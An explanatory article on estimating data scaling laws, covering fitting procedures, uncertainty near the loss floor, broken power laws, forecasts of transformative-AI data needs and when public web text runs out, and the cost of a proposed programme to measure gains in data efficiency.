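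Each run needs its own tuning. In their review of learning-curve research, *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) warn that the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of training data. A developer who tunes once and reuses the settings will therefore measure a worse curve than the method can achieve. For every model size, Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss.

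A program then searches for the constants that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which comes from the Chinchilla study. The program compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, and penalizes large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, which limits the influence of a single bad run. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the program repeats it from 4,500 different combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

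To test a fit, developers leave out the largest runs and predict their loss from the smaller ones. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) applies this test to hundreds of fits. It holds out the largest model in each family and requires at least three models per family. Because the loss fluctuates, it compares each prediction with several measurements near the end of training. The test checks extrapolation only as far as the held-out run. If the small runs stop at 1 billion tokens and the held-out run used 4 billion, a good prediction is weak evidence about a run on 100 billion.

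The last step is to estimate the uncertainty, commonly by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the runs and calculating the required data from each fit. The range should be given in tokens, since a narrow range of losses can correspond to a wide range of data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods give only a single curve, even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain.

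### Close to the irreducible loss

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats and its curve has an exponent of 0.24. The table shows how much more data the model would need to reach two target losses, given the lowest and highest floors that Kim and colleagues fitted to their three recipes.

| Target loss | Data needed if E = 1.89 | Data needed if E = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 times | 15 times |
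| 2.1 | 1,030 times | 4,250 times |

The two floors differ by only 0.07 nats. At a target loss of 2.5, using the higher floor reduces the remaining excess loss from 0.61 to 0.54, or by about a tenth. At 2.1, it reduces the excess from 0.21 to 0.14, or by a third, and the exponent 1/β (about 4.2) amplifies this to a fourfold difference in data. As the target approaches the floor, the required data grows without limit. A target of 1.95 would take about 190,000 times as much data with the lower floor and would be impossible to reach with the higher one.

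Errors in the predicted loss also matter more near the floor, E. With E at 1.89, a prediction that is 0.02 nats too low is equivalent to overestimating the amount of training data by about 15% at a loss of 2.5 and by about 50% at a loss of 2.1.

The table overstates the disagreement somewhat because it keeps β fixed. A fit to the same runs with a higher floor will usually have a larger exponent too, which partly compensates. Suppose the runs cover a tenfold range of data that ends at a loss of 3.0, and the true curve has a floor of 1.89 and an exponent of 0.24. A curve with a floor of 1.96 and an exponent of 0.252 matches it at both ends of that range and differs by at most 0.003 nats in between. On the second curve, reaching a loss of 2.1 takes about 2,800 times as much data, instead of 1,030. Measuring a difference of 0.003 nats reliably would take very consistent training runs, so the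 developer probably couldn't choose between the two curves.

### Equally good fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same ambiguity in published experiments. They applied the usual fitting procedure to four sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and those for Llama 3, then searched for other curves that fitted each set at least as well. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

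Mlodozeniec and Frei picked the curves with the most extreme predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run, which is about 17 times its data under the square-root rule. Developers routinely extrapolate that far. Under the same rule, the predictions differ by a factor of about 4 to 12 in data.

Some of the disagreement came from poor optimization. The usual procedure produced fitting errors 2% to 180% higher than the lowest possible, and a better search would have ruled out some of the extreme curves. But better optimization would not fully solve the problem, because on a set of artificial data, two curves whose errors were within 1% of the minimum differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted.

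Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the possible combinations of a curve's constants into regions. For each region, it calculates a lower limit on the fitting error and discards the region if that limit is higher than the error of the best fit found so far. This guarantees a nearly optimal fit. A related search finds the full range of predictions from the nearly optimal curves, which shows which predictions the measurements don't rule out. The range is not a confidence interval, because it gives unlikely curves the same weight as likely ones.

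### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed to fit a curve depends on how far the curve has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fitted a five-constant formula to image networks with some of their connections removed, and found that far fewer measurements than it had collected gave an accurate and stable fit. However, it tested each fit on the whole set of measurements, most of which lay within the range used for fitting.

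More runs reduce the uncertainty about the exponent only slowly. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used 150 measurements for each dataset and got standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03, similar to the 0.02 for the re-fitted Chinchilla exponent. In the example above, with the floor fixed at 1.89, reaching a loss of 2.5 takes 12 times as much data. An error of 0.02 in either direction changes that to between 10 and 15 times as much. For a loss of 2.1, the range is about 600 to 1,900 times.

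According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), the *Hitchhiker's Guide* found that training several small models sometimes gives a better estimate than training a single large one, because results vary with the random seed. The guide also found that models close in size to the target usually predict it best, and that including losses measured partway through training made fits substantially more accurate. Those losses need some care, because the learning-rate schedule distorts them.

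Nobody seems to have measured how often published fits replicate, but the re-fit of the Chinchilla data shows that even a very influential fit can contain a serious error. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, includes a checklist of what researchers should report, such as the number and sizes of the models, whether any data was repeated, how they counted parameters and whether the training code is public. The long dispute about the Kaplan and Chinchilla results was largely about such details.

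### Predicting how much data to collect

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) tested predictions of data requirements on seven image tasks, with full training sets of 7,000 to 1.28 million images. Three tasks required classifying images (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet), two required locating objects in ordinary photographs (VOC) or driving scenes (nuScenes), and two required labeling each part of a driving scene (BDD100K and nuScenes).

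In one study, researchers trained models on small subsets of the data for each task and fitted four kinds of curve to the scores: a power law, a logarithm, an algebraic root and an arctangent. All four predicted poorly when fitted to results from only the smallest subsets. On the three classification tasks, the power law's typical error was 24 to 39 points out of 100 when extrapolating from 10% of the data, and 5 to 6 points from half. Errors on the other tasks were smaller, at most 10 points from the smallest subsets and about 1 point or less from half of the data.

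Small errors in predicted accuracy can mean large errors in the estimated amount of data needed. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet takes about 900,000 images. When curves were fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, their predictions of the accuracy at 900,000 were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

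The direction of the error depended mainly on the type of curve. The power law, logarithm and algebraic root usually underestimated the data needed, while the arctangent usually overestimated it. On ImageNet, the arctangent fitted to 10% of the data had the lowest error in predicted accuracy, about 3 points, but its estimate of the data needed to reach 67% was 4.5 million images. An arctangent levels off, and where a curve is nearly flat, predicting accuracy slightly too low greatly increases the estimate of the data needed. A developer who chose the curve with the smallest prediction error would therefore have collected five times as many images as needed.

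Mahmood and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to collect the data in up to five rounds and refit the curve after each, so that each extrapolation is shorter. The other is to aim somewhat above the real target score, by an amount called a correction factor. They chose the smallest correction factor that would have led them to collect enough data for every target on CIFAR10, then used it on the other tasks.

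The table shows the results for the power law. Each number is the lowest ratio of data collected to data needed across the target scores, so a number below 1 means the developer would have missed at least one target.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| VOC | 1.08 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| nuScenes, locating objects | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
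| BDD100K | 0.49 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, labeling scenes | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

The correction was unreliable without several rounds of data collection. With a single round, it still led to collecting too little data for CIFAR100 and about 25 times too much for labeling nuScenes scenes. When only one round is possible, Mahmood and colleagues recommend fitting eight kinds of curve and using the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. These bounds contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification, but they can be too wide to be useful. For locating objects in nuScenes, starting from 10% of the data, they ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement.

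These figures come from a simulation that joins measured scores with straight lines, because retraining a model for every case would have cost too much. The simulation also assumes that neither the model nor the source of the images changes between rounds. Collecting data in rounds suits developers who pay people to label images. It is much less practical for a large language model, because each round could require another expensive training run.

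### Curves that change slope

A power law has the same exponent everywhere, but real curves sometimes bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one bend, or break, it is

L(D) = a + b × D^(−c₀) × (1 + (D/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

The constant a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. The excess loss falls with exponent c₀ well below the break at d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

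Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on a public collection of curves that plot error against the amount of training data. The formula extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. Its advantage was sometimes very large, as on one ImageNet task where its typical error was 0.7%, compared with 13% for a power law with a floor. But it did worse than a simpler formula on some other tasks, including a Caltech101 image task where its error was 20% and the power law's was 14%.

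On five curves of language model loss, the ordinary power law with a floor had errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken power law had errors of 0.04% to 0.10%. Leaving out the floor raised the error to 0.6% to 1.7%. Including the floor therefore reduced the error much more than allowing for a break did, at least over the range tested.

Each break adds three constants, so a formula with one break has six and needs more measurements. Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks by holding out the largest of the runs available for fitting. On some of GPT-3's benchmark curves, seven model sizes were enough to predict the score of an eighth. On many others, results varied so much between runs that accurate prediction would have needed considerably more.

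No formula can predict a sharp break from data that stops well short of it. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that learning sped up abruptly at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only with results from runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without any noise, they still needed results from runs with 415 examples, so repeating the smaller runs would not have helped.

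Viering and Loog describe a wider variety of shapes. In most comparisons, a power law with a floor fits best, but in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. The difference matters for forecasts because halving the excess error takes a fixed number of additional examples on an exponential curve, but a fixed multiple of the existing data on a power law. The decision-tree study compared the curves only on the data used to fit them, so it doesn't show which would have predicted better.

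More data can make performance worse, which a power law can't represent. The error of some simple classifiers peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features, though suitable regularization can remove the peak. In other cases, performance improves at first and then declines permanently. This can happen when training minimizes one measure, such as a loss, but the researcher reports another, such as accuracy.

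Viering and Loog concluded in 2021 that the power law was only a good candidate for neural networks, because the studies supporting it had rarely tested alternatives. The comparison by Caballero and colleagues strengthens the case for a power law in language-model loss but weakens the case for one in benchmark scores.

### How a bad extrapolation shows

Several common problems leave recognizable signs in the measurements.

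| Problem | Sign | Usual effect on the estimate of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly tuned large runs | The largest runs lie above the curve, and retuning lowers their loss | Too high |
| Changed data mix | The loss jumps when the source of the text changes | Too high or too low |
| Repeated text | Training loss keeps falling while validation loss levels off or rises | Too low, if each pass counts as new data |
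| Benchmark ceiling | The score flattens while the loss keeps falling | Too low, if the fit comes from the steep part |
| Change of slope | The exponent shifts when the smallest runs are left out | Too high or too low |

Poor tuning of one run can distort the forecast. Suppose three runs, each with ten times as much data as the one before, have losses of 5.24, 3.82 and 3.00 nats. The curve through them has a floor of 1.89 and an exponent of 0.24, which gives the earlier estimate that a loss of 2.1 requires 1,030 times as much data as the third run. If poor tuning raises the third run's loss to 3.02, the fitted floor rises to 2.00 and the estimate becomes about 9,600 times. More runs would reduce this effect, but large runs are the most expensive to tune and have the most influence on the fitted floor.

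A change in the data mix is a particular risk when a developer uses the best text first. If the text added later raises the coefficient B by 10%, a model with an exponent of 0.24 needs about 1.5 times as much data to reach the same loss. The developer could detect the difference before the large run by training a small model on each mix and testing both on the same held-out text.

Repetition causes a similar error when a forecast counts tokens processed instead of distinct tokens. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula, counting 40 passes over a corpus as 40 times its size overstates the data 2.7-fold. Even that formula can overestimate the value of heavy repetition. Kim and colleagues note that the fit excluded most of the overfitted runs, which would have shown where the formula fails.

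Benchmark scores have a maximum, but a logarithmic curve rises without limit, so Viering and Loog doubt the logarithmic trend that Sun and colleagues reported for image recognition. Predicting the loss first avoids part of this problem, but converting the loss into a score adds error.

A developer can look for a change of slope by refitting the curve several times, leaving out more of the smallest runs each time. If the exponent keeps moving in one direction, the curve is probably bending, and the largest runs are a better basis for extrapolation. Caballero and colleagues also suggest discarding measurements from before a sharp break, and using held-out runs to decide where to cut. Fitting to fewer runs makes the estimates of the floor and exponent less certain.

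## Forecasting how much data will be needed

A forecast for the whole field combines a data curve with how fast compute and the supply of text are growing, and how fast better methods reduce the text needed for a given result. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much data it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) projected when training sets would become as large as the supply of public text.

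### Data for transformative AI

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. From the proportions of existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain. The compute needed to train it is then

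training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, which Cotra set to 1,700 × P^0.8 in one example. H is the horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be close to one token for a model learning to write grammatical English, but years for a model learning to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do.

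For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the rule gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. The table converts this number into total experience for the three ranges of horizon length Cotra considered.

| Range | Median horizon | Total experience | Median training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 660 million years | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 650 billion years | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1 year | 650 trillion years | 10³⁸ |

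The compute figures come from full probability distributions, so they don't exactly equal the product of the central values.

Text alone could not supply this much experience. Cotra equated GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading. At that rate, 660 million years of reading is about 66,000 trillion tokens, more than 20 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the entire web. Cotra suggested that a model with a long horizon might also learn in simulated environments, competing and cooperating with copies of itself.

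She converted data needs into compute and estimated when a developer could afford that compute, so the supply of data doesn't limit her forecast. According to a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, she gave the three ranges in the table a combined weight of 65% and settled on a median date of 2050. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

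Developers now use more data than Cotra's rule implies. For a model with 405 billion parameters, her rule gives 3.3 trillion examples, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16 trillion tokens. The gap between her rule and the later Chinchilla ratio widens as models grow, because her rule raises the parameter count to the power 0.8, while the Chinchilla ratio increases data in proportion to parameters. At 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 20 tokens per parameter would be 6,000 trillion tokens, about nine times what her rule gives.

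Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress also looks too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that she assumed about 30% a year, compared with a more recent estimate of 200%. According to the retrospective, John Crox put recent growth rates into an updated version of her model, which moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. But the 30% and 200% figures describe compute, so they don't show that data needs fell at the same pace.

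### When public text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, from three numbers. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

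| Body of text | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public web archive | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

They then made two adjustments, which roughly cancel out. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after removing duplicates, but that repeating the remaining text during training could make it worth up to five times its size. This left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, which they expected to grow by 0% to 10% a year.

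For demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One continued the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and N = D/20, a compute-optimal run uses

D = √(20C/6)

tokens. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when limits on compute slow the second one.

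The median forecast was that training sets would match the stock in size in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. By then, the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter, this would happen about a year earlier.

Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue past that date. Their projection leaves out improvements in data efficiency, and they thought that such improvements, synthetic text and other kinds of data would probably overcome the shortage. They were less hopeful about private messages and closed platforms, which might delay the limit by about a year and a half but would raise serious privacy and legal problems. Paying people to write isn't practical, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

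### Comparison with recent training sets

Published training set sizes grew about as fast as Villalobos and colleagues expected, at least until early 2025. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. Most of the listed models from the next few months used fewer tokens than Qwen3, including Kimi K2 with 16 trillion and GLM 4.5 with 23 trillion.

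The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, listed at 150 trillion tokens. That figure seems to have been inferred from compute. Dividing the model's estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations by six times the 5.1 billion parameters it uses for each token gives 160 trillion tokens, which would include any repeated text.

Even the other totals may overstate the use of human text. Qwen3's developers included a lot of synthetic material, and Llama 4, listed at 30 trillion tokens, was trained on images as well as text. The list ends in August 2025, and several developers of leading closed models have not published the size of their training sets.

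Projecting from compute gives a similar result. Epoch AI reports that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that had gone into compute-optimal training on text, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Reaching the 5 × 10²⁸ operations in the forecast requires a hundredfold increase, which would take a little under three years at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of fivefold a year.

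Estimates of the stock are less certain than estimates of its use. According to Epoch AI's list, Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, well above the 130 trillion tokens in the table, and the largest public datasets are about ten times larger than the largest training sets. Dividing the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens by Qwen3's 36 trillion gives nearly the same ratio, 11.

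### A worked calculation

Suppose that the usable stock is ten times current use. Compute grows fourfold a year, so compute-optimal training sets double every year, while web text grows by a factor of 1.03, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite. Use then grows 2/1.03, or 1.94-fold, a year relative to the stock. The time until they are equal is

ln(stock / current use) / ln(growth of use / growth of stock) = ln 10 / ln 1.94 ≈ 3.5 years

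Counting from Qwen3's release in April 2025, the text would run out in late 2028, which agrees with the median forecast.

A one-off data multiplier of 5.17, the highest estimate from the experiments on 200 million tokens, delays the limit by about 2.5 years (ln 5.17 / ln 1.94). Avoiding the limit altogether requires data efficiency to grow 1.94-fold every year, doubling about every 12.5 months.

Better data efficiency does not by itself reduce the amount of text developers use. A developer following the compute-optimal rule would still double its training set every year with the new recipe, and would get a better model. The extra 2.5 years are therefore how much longer developers could match the performance of the old recipe trained on unlimited text.

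The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until text runs out | Required doubling time for data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.5 | 12.5 months |
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 3.0 | 10.7 months |
| Training sets grow 3.7-fold a year | 1.8 | 6.5 months |
| Web text grows by 10% a year | 3.9 | 13.9 months |
| Usable stock is 3 times current use | 1.7 | 12.5 months |
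| Usable stock is 30 times current use | 5.1 | 12.5 months |
| Tokens per parameter rise fivefold, once | 2.3 | 12.5 months |
| Tokens per parameter double every year | 2.3 | 8.2 months |

The 3.7-fold growth rate is Epoch AI's long-run estimate for language datasets. If the estimated size of the stock is wrong, the date changes but the required rate of progress doesn't, because that rate depends only on how fast use and supply grow. With a stock of 30 times current use instead of 3, the date is about 3.5 years later.

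### Training beyond the compute-optimal ratio

With a fixed compute budget, using r times as many tokens per parameter multiplies the number of tokens by √r, because the model has to shrink. A fivefold increase in the ratio therefore uses 2.2 times as much text and brings the limit forward by 1.2 years. A hundredfold increase would use ten times as much text and exhaust the stock immediately.

The date depends on how much the ratio will change, since current training sets already include any overtraining. Patel and Han say that leading models train at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, partly to make later reinforcement learning cheaper. Villalobos and colleagues found such extremes mainly among small models. They estimate that Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model trained at nearly 100 times the optimal ratio, but its 70-billion-parameter model at only about 10 times.

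Reinforcement learning can also reduce the demand for text. If a developer moved half of its training compute from text to reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal training set would shrink by a factor of √2. That would delay the limit by about half a year.

### Synthetic text

A fixed gain from synthetic text works like any other one-off multiplier. Kim and colleagues got a multiplier of up to 1.8 by rewriting documents with an outside model, which would add about 0.9 years. Yu and Xiong's highest estimate, 5.2, would add 2.5 years. Both figures come from small experiments with generators trained on other text.

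If developers could keep using models to generate useful new text, the supply of training data would grow with compute and might never run out. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a model can write a training set for another model of the same size with about a third of the compute needed for training. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or roughly 45 trillion tokens a year.

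Whether such synthetic text remains useful is much less clear. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output became less varied and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduced the problem. They found the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. Essays and historical explanations are harder to check, so synthetic text may extend the supply of training data for some skills long before it does for others.

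### The compute that data efficiency needs

The calculation assumes the 5.17 multiplier is available when text runs out, but developers would not yet have the compute for it. Kim and colleagues used at least 5,600 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on the same text to reach even a multiplier of 3.75 with an actual ensemble.

A developer that reached the limit with compute-optimal training would have no compute to spare. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year while text grew by 3% a year, it would need about 6.5 years to build up a 5,600-fold surplus of compute. The 3.75 multiplier makes up for only two years of missing text growth. Performance would therefore fall behind its earlier trend long before the developer could use the full method, although a smaller ensemble could provide part of the gain sooner.

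Repeating the text takes less compute. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, which adds about two years before the stock runs out. Four passes over the stock take the same compute as one pass over four times as much text, so repetition needs no more compute than continuing to add new text would. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already includes the benefit of repetition, so the two years can't be added to their date.

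### Could data efficiency double every year?

By some estimates, past progress has been fast enough. Ho and colleagues' preferred statistical fits imply that effective data doubled every 9 months or less, though the margins of error include no progress at all. Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning doubled every 5 to 11 months on several benchmarks. In the Slowrun competition, entrants more than tripled the data multiplier in about four months, partly by using more compute.

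There is also reason to expect faster progress than in the past. Developers had little incentive to save text while it was plentiful, and they left simple improvements untried. Kim and colleagues got a multiplier of about two largely by raising one standard setting. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on training corpora, since much of that work consists of trying different data and measuring the result.

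The comparison with children suggests that data efficiency could still improve, though it doesn't show how. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a child hears. If that whole gap could be closed, data efficiency could double every 12.5 months for about 17 years.

Controlled experiments on recipes suggest much slower progress. Patel and Han found that better recipes improved compute efficiency 1.24-fold a year, which the square-root rule converts to 1.11-fold for data. At that rate, data efficiency would take more than six years to double, and the text would last 4.1 years instead of 3.5. Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year for compute converts to 1.73-fold for data, which would make the text last about 20 years. The date the text runs out is this sensitive to the rate of progress because threefold a year is close to the rate at which it would never run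 out, about 3.8-fold a year for compute.

Better corpora can't easily fill the gap, because stricter filtering uses up the stock of web pages faster.

Another reason for Cotra's skepticism was that researchers had used stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, for decades without dramatically improving its sample efficiency. She thought human-level efficiency was more likely to come from models that learn how to learn than from a better hand-written training algorithm. Training such a model might take an enormous amount of experience, because each example could last months or years.

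The evidence supports a delay of a few years better than continuous doubling. The large multipliers come from techniques that developers had neglected, such as strong weight decay and ensembles, and each can be added only once. To keep pace for a decade, data efficiency would have to improve more than 750-fold, and nobody has shown even a fivefold gain on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### A measurement programme

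Better forecasts need a direct measurement of how quickly improved training recipes reduce the amount of data needed. Researchers could take one recipe from every second year since 2019, use each to train models on several amounts of distinct text, and allow enough compute for performance to stop improving. Separate studies have already covered most parts of this design.

| Requirement | Closest existing study | What is missing |
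|---|---|---|
| Dated recipes | Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | Recipes designed for repeated text |
| Several amounts of distinct text | Xu and colleagues, four amounts and five model sizes | A range wider than 100 to 400 million tokens |
| Ample compute | Kim and colleagues | Recipes from earlier years |
| Corpus varied separately | Patel and Han, 49 combinations | More than one run per combination |
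| Equal tuning | Kim and colleagues, for every model size | The same search for old recipes |
| Fixed tests | NanoGPT Slowrun | Several kinds of text, and a hidden test set |
| Yearly repetition | BabyLM | Unchanged rules and reruns of past winners |

Equal tuning would be the hardest requirement to enforce. For each amount of text, every recipe should get the same number of trial runs to tune the learning rate, weight decay, model size and number of passes over the text. Researchers would also have to decide which settings belong to an old recipe. A sensible approach is to report its results with both the original and the best weight decay, because the difference shows how much of the gain the old recipe could have achieved through tuning alone.

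The tests should stay the same every year and include ordinary web text, code and benchmarks. Keeping part of each test secret would make it harder to tune recipes to the test. Xu and colleagues tested their main method with five random seeds, which would be a useful standard for the small runs. For each corpus, the organizers should also record how much raw text its filter consumed, so that forecasters can compare demand with the stock of web pages.

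Synthetic text needs a separate test. Patel and Han suggest taking a small, high-quality corpus and comparing training on synthetic text generated from it against training for several passes over the original. The model that generates the text should be trained only on that corpus.

### What it would cost

Most of the cost comes from training on the largest amount of text. The table gives costs for a model with seven parameters per distinct token, trained for eight passes over the text, the same proportions as Kim and colleagues' largest single model. These costs assume that an Nvidia H100 processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs about $2 an hour, the price implied by the Slowrun baseline.

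| Distinct tokens | Parameters | Operations per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7 billion | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | $5 |
| 400 million | 2.8 billion | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | $75 |
| 1.6 billion | 11 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
| 6.4 billion | 45 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | $19,000 |

Each step costs 16 times as much as the one before because the model and the corpus both grow fourfold. Testing four recipes on three corpora, with 30 tuning runs at each of the three smaller sizes and three runs at the largest, would cost about $1.15 million. At the same prices, the 49 combinations in Patel and Han's grid would cost about $200.

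In each later year, the organizers would need to run only three new combinations: the new recipe on a reference corpus, a reference recipe on the new corpus, and the new recipe on the new corpus. This would cost about $290,000 a year. Salaries and failed runs would add to these costs, and testing ensembles of five models would multiply the cost of those runs by five. Old recipes would probably cost less because they overfit before reaching such large model sizes. The first year would take only about a six-hundredth of the compute used for the largest known training run.

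A 64-fold range of text is wide enough to detect a modest change in slope. If a new recipe raised the data exponent from 0.24 to 0.27, its multiplier would grow about 1.7-fold between the smallest and largest corpora. At the largest size, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss would change the multiplier by only about 5%. The results would still have to be extrapolated more than 5,000-fold, from 6.4 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion, so fitting errors would remain large. A developer could narrow that gap by repeating one old and one new recipe on 100 billion distinct tokens, which would cost nearly $5 million per run with the same proportions.
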